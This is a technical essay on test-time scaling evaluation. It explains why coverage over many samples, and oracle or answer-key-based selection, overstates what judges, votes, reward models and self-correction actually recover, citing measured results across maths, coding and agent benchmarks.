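Their positive result concerns a judge only slightly better than chance. Suppose that, given a correct and a wrong sample, the judge picks the correct one with probability 1/2 + σ. The system runs the judge r times and takes the majority vote. If the votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). If 60% of single votes are right, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 votes and 98% with 101.

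For a whole pool of k samples, they bound the chance of failing to pick a correct one by

P(no correct sample) + k²(1−β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

Here m is the number of critic votes on each sample, and β is the chance that a critic rejects a wrong sample. This version assumes that critics never reject a correct sample, though an extension allows for false rejections. The factor k² covers all the pairs in which a wrong sample might beat a correct one. Drawing more samples lowers the chance of having no correct sample but gives the judge more wrong ones to rule out. More judging reduces only the selection error.

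The bound is very conservative. With eight samples, no critics and a judge that is right 60% of the time, it requires about 360 votes per pair to guarantee a selection error below 5%.

For repeated votes to make a judge reliable, the judge must be better than chance on every pair of a correct and a wrong sample, not just on average, and its votes must be independent. Suppose a judge is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the other 40%. Its average accuracy is 60%, and taking the majority of 101 votes on each pair leaves it at 60%.

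The SWE-bench judge seems to be partly like this. Without critics, one vote per pair gave a score of 75.5%, three votes gave 76.2%, and fifteen gave 75.9%, although fifteen votes cost 75 cents more per task than three. After a few votes, most of the judge's remaining mistakes are probably ones it makes repeatedly. Correcting them takes new information, such as access to the rest of the code, which improved selection in another of the paper's experiments.

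### Uncertainty in the scores

Choosing a selection rule's settings on the test problems inflates its score. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried several critic thresholds and tournament formats on the same 500 tasks they used for their main result. The scores ranged from 74.6% to 76.4%, and the headline figure is the highest of them. Requiring three of the five critic votes, which matches the paper's usual threshold of one half, gives 76.2%, or one task fewer.

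The harm there is negligible, but it grows with the number of rules and shrinks with the number of problems. If fifty unrelated rules each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them would typically score about 70% on a set of 30 problems. Choosing the rule on other problems avoids this. Shihab and colleagues split each dataset in half, made all their choices on one half, and tested on the other half once. Yang and colleagues fixed their 350 test tasks before running any model on them.

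Another mistake is to treat every sample as independent evidence. Eight patches for each of 500 tasks make 4,000 patches, but patches for the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all 4,000 were independent, the standard error of the 68.4% would be 0.7 percentage points. If the patches for each task always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2.1 points. The actual standard error is between these values and probably closer to 2.1, since eight patches per task solved only about 11 percentage points more of the tasks than one patch did.

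The usual solution is to compute one score per problem and look at how the scores vary across problems. Drawing more samples makes each problem's score more exact, but it can't make up for having few problems. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 20,000 new sets of tasks at random from the original ones, with repeats, to see how much the average changed. They kept all the results for a task together, which matters when comparing two rules because both rules were applied to the same easy and hard tasks. On 292 saved maths pools, a model judge with a fallback picked 186 correct answers and majority vote picked 182. The interval for the difference included zero, so the judge may be no better than the vote.

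The bootstrap fails when every problem gives the same result. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compares two versions of pass@k and finds no difference between them for one model on four benchmarks. Every resample then also gives a difference of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the true difference may not be zero. Two scores that agree on all of 30 problems could still differ on nearly 10% of problems in general.

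Using one sample per problem adds a lot of noise, even when the aim is just to rank models. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, collected 80 answers per question from each of 20 models on four maths competitions, with 30 questions in each. They then ranked the models using only one answer per question. Even the best ranking methods ordered roughly 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models differently from the ranking based on all 80 answers.

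Samples can also depend on one another in ways that make the pass@k formula invalid. If an agent can read its earlier attempts, or if the software returns a stored response to a repeated request, four samples drawn from the pool are not equivalent to four fresh attempts.

### Picking the best of several models

Some studies use an oracle to pick a model, rather than a sample, for each problem. The gap between this oracle and the best single model is meant to show how much could be gained from a router, a program that decides which model handles each problem. Noise tends to inflate this gap because the oracle can pick a model that solved a problem by luck and may well fail on it next time. Picking a saved sample doesn't carry this risk, since a correct sample stays correct even if the model was lucky to produce it.

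Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a model that reads images and text, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as solved by a copy if at least 10% of its answers were correct, which meant at least two of the 16. Choosing the best copy for each problem solved 11.3 percentage points more problems than always using the best single copy.

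Luck could produce such a gap. If all five copies each have a 5% chance of answering some problem correctly, none of them truly reaches 10%. Each still has a 19% chance of getting at least two of its 16 answers right, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the five does.

Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated the total effect by shuffling each problem's 80 graded answers into five new groups of 16, which removed any real difference between the copies. The gap still averaged 9.6 points. In a second check, they chose the best copy for each problem using eight of its answers and scored it on the other eight, which left a gap of 2.0 points. None of the routers they tried gave a detectable gain.

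These results don't rule out small real differences. In simulations with a true gap of about five points, the shuffling test detected it only half the time, and raising the number of answers per copy from 16 to 64 increased that to 90%. The test did detect real specialisation when one copy was trained harder on geometry and another on general visual maths. The gap was 5.4 points, against 3.2 from shuffling, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, no router gained anything at the 10% threshold. At a 70% threshold, sending each problem to the copy trained on its dataset gained 1.9 points, with an interval that started at zero.

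The share of the gap that is noise varies widely between studies. *VidRouteBench* (2026) compares settings for generating videos, and 47% of the gap remained when the best setting was chosen on one random seed and scored on another. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that most of the gap was real. Its oracle score for nine language models was 82.7% with one answer each, and the score stayed close to that when a model was counted as correct only if it got the majority of ten answers right. Different models probably have more stable strengths than copies of one model that differ only in their seed.

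Even when all the models are very good, using a single answer from each can give a misleading gap between the oracle and the best model. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best of three models scored 96.1%. The oracle scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which stored answers were used, so the apparent gain ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 points. Some newer work corrects for this, including *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which computes an oracle over 21 models.

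Shihab and colleagues prove that the bias can also go the other way. They treat each model's one answer to a problem as fixed, so the only randomness is in which problems are chosen. The oracle's score is then right on average, but the best single model's score is too high, because the evaluator picked that model for doing well on those same problems. The estimated gap between the two scores is therefore too small on average. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap is too narrow, because it ignores uncertainty about which model is best. For eight small models on 300 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the estimated gap was 9.7 points. The ordinary interval ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, and one that allowed for the choice of model ran from 1.6 to 18.1.

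## How much of the coverage real selection recovers

The SWE-bench judges recovered about three quarters of the rise from pass@1 to coverage. In other experiments, selection recovered anywhere from none of the rise to nearly all of it, depending mostly on how much information about each sample is available to the selection rule.

Five rules are in common use. The table includes the extra work that each needs to choose among eight samples.

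| Selection rule | What it picks | Extra work for eight samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | None | A common wrong answer wins |
| Reward model | The highest score from a model trained to grade answers | 8 short scoring passes | A few wrong answers get very high scores |
| Judging one at a time | The sample that a model most often calls correct | 8 readings per round of votes | Several samples tie for the top score |
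| Pairwise comparison | The sample with the most wins when a model compares two at a time | 7 comparisons in a knockout, 28 for all pairs | The judge repeats its mistakes |
| Self-written tests | The program that passes the most tests | Writing the tests and running every program | A test can contain the same mistake as the program |

### Why voting levels off

If a model produces each possible answer to a question with a fixed probability, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the pool grows. A large enough vote therefore almost always picks the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

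As the number of samples k grows, coverage tends to a higher limit than voting. If the correct answer to a question has probability p, then k samples include it with probability 1 − (1−p)^k, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. The limit for coverage is therefore the share of questions with p above zero. Question C, where 10% of the samples were correct and 60% gave the same wrong answer, counts towards this limit but not the one for voting.

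For example, a model might face two questions with two possible answers each, and answer the easier one correctly 60% of the time and the harder one 40%.

| Samples | Vote right on the easier question | Vote right on the harder question | Average for voting | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | over 99.9% |

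Voting improves on one question exactly as fast as it gets worse on the other, so a hundred extra samples don't raise average accuracy. On real benchmarks, voting usually helps at first because wrong answers are scattered, as they are on question B. The gains stop once there are enough samples for the most likely answer to win on nearly every question.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved this limit and measured it on saved answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that, while coverage rose to 88%. Voting therefore recovered about 30% of the gap between single-answer accuracy and coverage.

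The correct answer received a majority of the votes on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems that voting solved, the correct answer won without a majority, as in B.

Bay and Yearick conclude that a few dozen samples are enough for voting. That seems right for a benchmark average, though single questions can need many more. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 52% and 48%, a vote of 101 samples picks the likelier one only about two thirds of the time. Raising the limit on voting accuracy requires changing the answer probabilities, for instance with a better model. Bay and Yearick suggest that more varied prompts or a higher temperature might also raise it, but they left testing this for later work.

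Voting requires no compute beyond generating the samples, but generating them can take a lot. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that only a rule for stopping early can reduce this compute, because a rule applied to a finished pool acts after the samples have been generated. One such method stops after several answers in a row agree, and another stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Both use fewer samples on easy questions, but they also stop early on questions like C, where most of the samples agree on a wrong answer.

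Answers that rarely match exactly need a variant of voting. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models gave coordinates for where to click on a screen, and the selection rule picked the click closest overall to the others. With eight samples, coverage was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points above the accuracy of a single answer at temperature zero, depending on the model. The selection rule changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so it recovered at most about 6% of the available gain. When the temperature-zero answer was wrong, often only one or two of the eight clicks were right, and the rule selected from the larger cluster of wrong ones.

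### Reward models and noisy verdicts

A reward model scores each response to a question. Scoring usually takes much less compute than generating the response because the reward model doesn't have to write anything. The system then returns the response with the highest score, or adds up the scores of responses that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Brown and colleagues tested both of these methods in 2024, along with plain majority voting, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 10,000 answers to each problem. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the best of the three selection rules rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

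Going from 100 to 10,000 samples added about twenty problems to coverage but only about one more correct final answer. At 10,000 samples, 126 problems had a correct answer among their samples, and the best rule selected it for 53 of them. Bay and Yearick calculated from the same data that a single sample was right 27% of the time. Selection therefore recovered about 24% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage at 100 samples, and 20% at 10,000.

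The same model did better on GSM8K, whose problems are easier. A single sample was right 77% of the time, voting levelled off at 87%, and coverage reached 100%, so voting recovered about 43% of the gap between a single sample and coverage. When the model is stronger or the benchmark is easier, the model's most likely answer is correct on more questions.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers on GSM8K were lucky guesses, which could explain the poor selection because a checker would have no sound reasoning to recognise. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found that over 90% of it was valid. On the problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 pieces of reasoning were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. A better checker would therefore usually have had sound reasoning to recognise,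 at least on GSM8K. Lucky guesses may be more common on harder problems.

The problem whose answer key was wrong also shows how very large pools of attempts can inflate coverage. The model matched the wrong answer at least three times in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted as solved.

Larger pools of samples are more likely to contain a wrong answer that a reward model scores above every correct one. If one sample in 500 is such an answer, a pool of ten has about a 2% chance of containing one, and a pool of a thousand has an 86% chance. Hariri and colleagues found a similar decline when they selected answers by average log-probability, the score the Codex researchers had used. On competition maths questions, its accuracy fell from 75.56% to 65.83% as the pools grew. With 80 samples per question, voting was right on 78.33% of questions, and coverage was 91.67%.

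In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) isolated the effect of a checker's accuracy. The small model OLMo-2 1B wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou graded the answers with the answer key, then flipped some verdicts at random to imitate checkers of different quality. Another checker tested only whether an answer was in the requested format.

| Selection method | Accuracy | Recovery |
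|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% | 0% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| Format-only checker | 21.3% | 1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Answer key (coverage) | 77.2% | 100% |

The format-only checker was almost useless because nearly every answer passed it. On the GSM8K test set, 94% of the model's answers had the right format, and most of those were wrong.

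A checker that was right 90% of the time lost 43% of the gain. Applying the resampling formula to the model's average success rate would predict 70% accuracy, well above the measured 53.1%. The formula has to be applied to each question separately, and the model was rarely or never right on many questions.

Selecting answers with a checker that had 30% of its verdicts flipped did worse than voting, even though the verdicts were still informative about which answers were correct. This is probably because the selection relied on a single verdict, while the vote used all 32 samples. Taking a vote among the accepted samples would probably have worked better, because random errors would partly cancel out. This helps less with real checkers, which tend to make the same mistake on similar wrong answers.

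### Judging one at a time or in pairs

A language model can also judge samples one at a time, like the SWE-bench critics, or in pairs, like the comparator. Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared both approaches with majority voting on the same saved answers to GSM-Plus, a set of 1,319 varied grade-school maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight answers to each problem, and Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, judged them. A single answer was right 49.1% of the time. Recovery is in brackets.

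| Samples | Coverage | Majority vote | Judging one at a time | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 49.6% (3%) | 57.0% (54%) | 60.2% (77%) |
| 4 | 75.0% | 59.7% (41%) | 61.2% (47%) | 69.7% (80%) |
| 8 | 83.6% | 66.9% (52%) | 62.8% (40%) | 75.5% (77%) |

Voting is nearly useless with two samples, because the answers either agree or tie. It improves with more samples, and by eight it beats a judge that evaluates answers one at a time.

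That judge often gave the top score to more than one answer, because it accepted 96% of correct answers but also 35% of wrong ones. Such ties occurred on 56% of problems with two samples and 93% with eight, and the rule had no good way to break them. A direct comparison forces the judge to look for a difference. When given a correct and a wrong answer, it declared a tie 18% of the time, and when it did pick one, it was right 97% of the time.

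The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of comparisons it requires, which grows from 28 for 8 samples to 8,128 for 128 samples. A knockout tournament requires far fewer, one less than the number of samples. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a version in which several judges, each checking a different aspect of the answers, vote on every match.

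In a knockout, one bad decision can eliminate the only correct sample. That sample has to win three matches in a pool of eight and seven in a pool of 128. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the sample has an 86% chance of surviving in the smaller pool and a 70% chance in the larger one. If the judge is right 75% of the time, these chances drop to 42% and 13%.

Selection is easier when a pool contains several correct samples. On GPT-5.4 nano's SWE-bench patches, a knockout tournament with three votes per comparison recovered 64% of the gain for about 5 cents per task. Comparing every pair recovered 73% for about 20 cents.

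Pairwise comparison also works when a model judges its own answers. In *V1* (2026), it raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% to 63.9%. The method focuses on comparisons whose outcome is uncertain, and it did better than comparing random pairs.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (November 2026) has some of the strongest recent results for this kind of selection. Its method, SCORPIO, has a model choose among 128 of its own answers. SCORPIO did better than judging answers one at a time and better than the tournaments of *V1*, but its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage across six settings.

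That gap is much smaller than the 42 points Brown and colleagues found at 100 samples in 2024. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but figures from 2024 clearly overstate how much coverage good selection now fails to recover.

More judging doesn't close the rest of the gap because some of the judge's errors are systematic, as they seemed to be on SWE-bench. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* found systematic errors even in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

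### Choosing among agent runs

An agent's run can include dozens of searches, page visits and calculations, and a judge may have to repeat much of this work to check the result.

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao et al., 2026) tested selection on 209 tasks that start from real photos, screenshots or diagrams. In one, an agent has to match a floor to a photo, look up the product and calculate its cost for a given room. Gemini 3 Flash attempted every task up to 16 times, then scored its own runs.

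| Runs | Random pick | Highest-scored run | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1% | 24.9% | 26.1% | 83% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 26.3% | 34.2% | 51% |
| 8 | 17.1% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 44% |
| 16 | 18.1% | 30.6% | 51.7% | 37% |

Selected accuracy kept rising, but coverage rose much faster. With 16 runs, the pool contained a correct answer for 108 tasks, and the model picked a correct one for 64 of them. Recovery at 16 runs is 31% rather than 37% when measured from the 21.05% that Su and colleagues report for a single run.

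The gain was still enough for the weaker model to overtake Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that scored 27.3% with one run per task. The weaker model needed eight runs per task, plus the judging to choose among them.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, ran a similar experiment on General AgentBench, which combines search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one run to four raised coverage by an average of about 50% in relative terms. They compared coverage with the results of three ways of choosing a run, which they call self-choice, pairwise comparison and majority voting. All three fell short of coverage, and some results got worse as the number of runs increased.

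The self-choice figure, however, measures how often the agent judged a correct run to be correct. This is t in the resampling formula, the chance that the checker accepts a correct sample. It isn't a selected accuracy, because an agent that approved all its runs would score 100% even if it often submitted a wrong answer. The pairwise result does measure selected accuracy. The agent compared the runs two at a time, kept the one it judged better each time, and earned credit only if the last one left was correct.

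Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an outside judge and found that it generally did worse than the agents judging their own runs. They suggest that models find their own reasoning easier to assess. However, GPT-5's score was below pass@1 even with a single run. The score cannot have measured selection, because any selection rule would return the only run available. If they also scored GPT-5 only on correct runs, the agents could have done better just by being lenient with their own work.

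In *GRACE* (2026), agents answered questions about tables of data, and a selector either chose one of four candidate answers or rejected them all and asked for another attempt. At least one candidate was correct in 77.6% of 263 decisions. The selector returned a correct one in 66.9% of all decisions, or 86.3% of those where one was available. A random pick would have been right in 62.9% of all decisions, so the selector recovered only 27% of the gap between random picking and coverage. Majority voting, at 63.1%, recovered about 1%.

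The 27% figure makes the selector look a little worse than it is, because it counts every rejection as a failure even though almost half of the affected questions got a correct answer on a later attempt.

### What the judge has to work with

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often their judges preferred a correct sample to a wrong one. Recovery was highest where the judges were good at this. A tie counts as half right in the last column.

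| Task | Samples | One sample | Selected | Coverage | Recovery | Judge's accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, two hardest levels | 8 | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% | 90% |
| GSM-Plus | 8 | 49.1% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 77% | 88% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programs) | 5 | 70.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% | 68% |

A maths question and its solution contain everything needed to check the answer, so the judge can redo the calculation and see where two solutions differ. On the MATH problems, majority voting over the same answers scored 58.6%, a recovery of 37%, because it used only the final answers, not the reasoning.

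On MATH, the judge generated about 195,000 tokens per problem, while all eight answers together took fewer than 6,000. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is newer than the model that generated the answers but has fewer parameters. It generated so much text that it probably solved many of the problems itself, so part of the 85% may reflect its own ability at maths.

A software patch is harder to judge because its effect depends on code that isn't in the patch. When Qwen3.6-27B judged patches one at a time, it accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones. An accepted patch was therefore no more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

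Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the effect of this missing information directly. They took a fixed pool of eight patches by Qwen3.6-27B for each SWE-bench Verified issue, with coverage of 79.2%, and changed only what the judge could read. When the judge saw only the issue and the two patches it was comparing, its accuracy on pairs was 54%, barely above chance, and the system solved 67.0% of the issues. When the judge could also read the rest of the code, its accuracy on pairs rose to 59%, and the system solved 69.6%, or 13 more issues from the same patches.

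They report that recovery rose from 24% to 40%. These figures imply that a single patch was right about 63.2% of the time, but elsewhere they give 66.4% for a random patch from a Qwen3.6-27B pool with the same coverage. With 66.4% as the baseline, recovery would rise from 5% to 25%, which is a similar improvement but a much lower level.

Recovery also varied with the model that wrote the patches. In the comparison across models, a judge without access to the code solved 72.3% of the issues by choosing from a pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches, a recovery of 46%. The same judging method recovered 69% on patches by GPT-5.4 nano, 58% on those by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 27% on those by Gemma 4 31B.

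Choosing the shortest Gemma patch for each issue solved 62.8% of issues, compared with 61.0% for the judge's choices. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the shortest patch solved only 29.4%, compared with 53.8% for a random patch. A simple selection rule that works for one model may fail badly for another, so it needs testing on each.

Running a sample often gives better information than reading it. On LiveCodeBench, discarding the programs that failed each problem's example tests scored 75.2%, the same as the judge, without any judging. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, a simple program can check whether a plan works. The first plan was right 59.5% of the time. With five plans per puzzle, both the judges and the checking program raised this to 99.0%. Generating and judging the plans took 114 million tokens in total, while generating them for the checking program took 18 million.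 Stopping at the first valid plan would have taken 6 million.

Formal proofs are a similar case. On hard problems from miniF2F, a set of maths problems stated in formal language, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model judge five proofs per problem without running the Lean proof checker. Using the model's choices raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%. Coverage was 32.3%, so selection recovered 43% of the possible gain, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.064). A system that ran Lean on all five proofs would have reached the full 32.3%.

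When no tests come with a task, the system can write its own and choose the program that passes the most. Running the programs adds information, but if the model misunderstands the task, it may write a wrong program and a test that expects the same wrong result. The tests that e-Otter++ wrote for real bug reports were also often faulty, so a correct patch can easily pass fewer of them than a wrong one.

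A judge can also select answers by the wrong criterion. In CommonGen, a model must write a sentence that includes a given set of concepts. The model's first sentence succeeded 80.5% of the time, but choosing among five sentences by pairwise comparison lowered this to 72.7%. The judge presumably chose sentences that read well, even if they left out a required concept.

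## How checker access gets counted as the system's own ability

Selection often recovers less than half of the rise from pass@1 to coverage, yet people still quote coverage as if users would see that success rate. They usually don't intend to mislead. A benchmark must include the correct answers to grade anything, so an evaluator can find the one good attempt among 250 with almost no extra effort or expense. A selection rule takes work to build, costs money to run and lowers the score.

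On coding benchmarks, evaluators often use the same tests to pick a program and to grade it. The picked program then passes whenever any candidate would, so the results don't show how hard it would have been to pick a passing program without those tests.

Charts of coverage add to the confusion because their smooth curves look like a property of the model alone, although every point also depends on the checker. Coverage can't fall as the pool grows, because a correct sample stays in the pool. Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks, coverage c follows the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants. They compare this to the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it.

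The word "solved" can also mislead. Pythia-160M, a model in the same paper that is tiny by recent standards, got 0.27% of the MATH problems right with a single answer and 57% right at least once in 10,000 answers. "Pythia solves 57% of MATH" is true if "solves" means "gets right at least once in 10,000 attempts", but hardly anyone would read it that way.

### Many attempts against one

The best-known comparison of this kind is also from Brown and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects. With one attempt per issue, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one patch passed the benchmark's tests for 56%. The abstract compares this with the single-attempt record of 43%, which was held by a system combining GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

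One system had 250 attempts and used the benchmark's tests to choose among them, while the other had one attempt without access to the tests. The paper treats this comparison as fair because it considers unit tests a tool the system could run itself, and it therefore counts any rise in coverage as a rise in performance.

That holds for a developer who already has a test for the bug. But before the bug is fixed, developers usually have only the project's older tests. Some developers write a test for the bug first, but that is part of the work of fixing it.

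To match the 43% record, a selection rule would have to recover 68% of the rise from 15.9% to 56%. Among the SWE-bench judges described earlier, only those choosing among GPT-5.4 nano's patches did that well, and they had eight patches per issue to choose from rather than 250. DeepSeek might still have beaten the record with good selection, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The paper's cost comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale. Both models used the same agent software. With five DeepSeek attempts per issue, at least one attempt fixed the issue 29.6% of the time, for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% of the issues with one attempt each, for $51. To match Claude, a selection rule would have to keep 79% of the gain DeepSeek gets from making five attempts instead of one, and judging the attempts would add to the cost.

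A smaller problem is that on 11.3% of the issues, the tests didn't consistently pass or fail the same patch, so one of the 250 attempts could easily pass by luck. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those issues, so this kind of luck doesn't explain the 56%.

Comparisons like this are easy to spot when both sample counts appear next to the scores, but easier to miss on a chart that shows one system as a rising curve and the other as a flat line.

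### Retries that stop at the right answer

Self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again, can also obscure the number of attempts. Several papers from 2023 reported large gains from this method. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that two of these papers had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model got another try only if its current answer was wrong.

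They repeated the experiment with up to two retries, first with the key and then without it.

| Model and questions | First answer | Retries stopped by the key | Retries without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

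When a self-correction loop checks answers against the answer key, it leaves correct ones alone, so accuracy cannot fall. Without the key, the model has to decide whether to keep its answer, and the models tested did this poorly. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct GSM8K answer to a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so the benefit of having the answer key can be calculated. If GPT-3.5 had retried the questions it first got wrong by guessing at random among the options not yet ruled out, two guesses would have fixed half of those questions and raised the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Nearly all of the apparent self-correction could therefore come from using the answer key to decide when to stop.

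The results without the key no longer hold for language models in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without any answer key and found a significant gain on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The gains were largest on SAT puzzles, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Finding such values is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by working through the formula, so the question itself gives the model a usable checker. An earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available.

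The answer key would still make a large difference on questions without such a check. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after self-correction, which changed 10.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Using the answer key to stop self-correction once an answer was right would have prevented the second kind of change and raised the score to 44.7%.

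Stav and colleagues compared self-correction against a single answer, not against a vote over the same number of model calls, so some of their gains may come from the extra computation.

A paper with this fault may never mention pass@k. The signs are phrases such as "until correct" or "up to five retries", and a score that never drops from one round to the next.

### Search that finds more than it returns

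Search methods are more elaborate than a retry loop, and their names suggest an explanation for any gain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed several such methods in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. Their tasks came from DisasterBench, where a model plans a response to a disaster by chaining some of 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches one that experts have validated.

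For each of 183 tasks, GPT-4o-mini wrote roughly 30 plans by each method, and the methods used nearly the same number of tokens. A structural check removed malformed plans, and the most frequent remaining plan became the answer.

| Method | Tasks with a correct plan in the pool | Tasks with a correct plan selected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 |
| Independent sampling with the tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |
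| Search mixing five reasoning methods | 146 | 123 |

The mixed search beats independent sampling by seven tasks on the oracle's count, but by only two when counting the plans it returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The third row shows why the tree search does better. In the tested configuration, the program never built on an earlier plan, so it was ordinary repeated sampling with a different prompt. Independent sampling with that prompt had the same advantage. Huang and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths questions. The debate scored 83.0% using nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

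The choice of measure can change which method looks better. In one run with another model, Qwen3.5-9B, independent sampling had a correct plan among its candidates for more tasks than the tree search did (162 against 157), but it returned a correct plan as its final answer for fewer (128 against 133). Differences this small could be noise.

More sampling mostly widened the gap between oracle-checked and selected accuracy. In the first Qwen run, independent sampling had produced a correct plan for 107 tasks after one attempt and 159 after 34. Selected accuracy reached 124 to 129 tasks by the fourth attempt and stayed there. The oracle-checked score rose by 52 tasks with the extra sampling, but a user would have received correct plans for 22 of them.

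An exact-match rule can reject plans that differ only trivially from the reference, which would make the gap look larger than it is. To test this, the researchers examined 60 cases in which a plan marked wrong had outvoted a correct one. In 57 of them, the winning plan had a real mistake, such as the wrong tool or the wrong input to a later step. On one task, 22 plans used building damage assessment, while the two correct plans used change detection.

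They also tried using a model as a judge, showing it the top three plans and the tool descriptions. In 181 cases, the vote had picked a wrong plan although a correct one was among the top three. The judge found the correct plan in 90 of these, compared with about 66 expected from guessing. Reported alone, this result would overstate the judge's usefulness, because identifying those 181 cases requires the answer key. When the judge reviewed every case where the plans disagreed, it fixed the same 90 but overturned 175 correct choices.

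This version of the error seems to me the hardest to notice, because the judge has no access to the answers and the oracle is used only to choose the judge's test cases.

Programs are easier to check than plans, but selecting the right one can still fail. ARC-AGI is a family of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *03 State of the art*, a competitor's notes on the ARC-AGI-2 version, describes a tree search that found a right answer to 30% of the puzzles within 250 model calls, but scored only 19% when limited to two answers. A program can reproduce every example pair and still get the new grid wrong, although the competitor had expected choosing the correct code to be "more or less trivial".

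### The best of eleven models, or of twenty runs

An oracle can also choose among models. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tested eleven models on writing short programs for 2,329 problems about mathematical objects such as permutations and graphs. Each model wrote one program per problem, which had to pass every hidden test case. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 49.29% of the problems. For 60.54% of the problems, at least one of the eleven models wrote a correct program.

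Dan correctly calls the second figure an oracle and a ceiling, since a user would have to know which model to trust on each problem to reach it. Every problem comes with up to five worked examples, so a user could at least run all eleven programs on those and discard the ones that fail, but the paper doesn't measure what score this would achieve.

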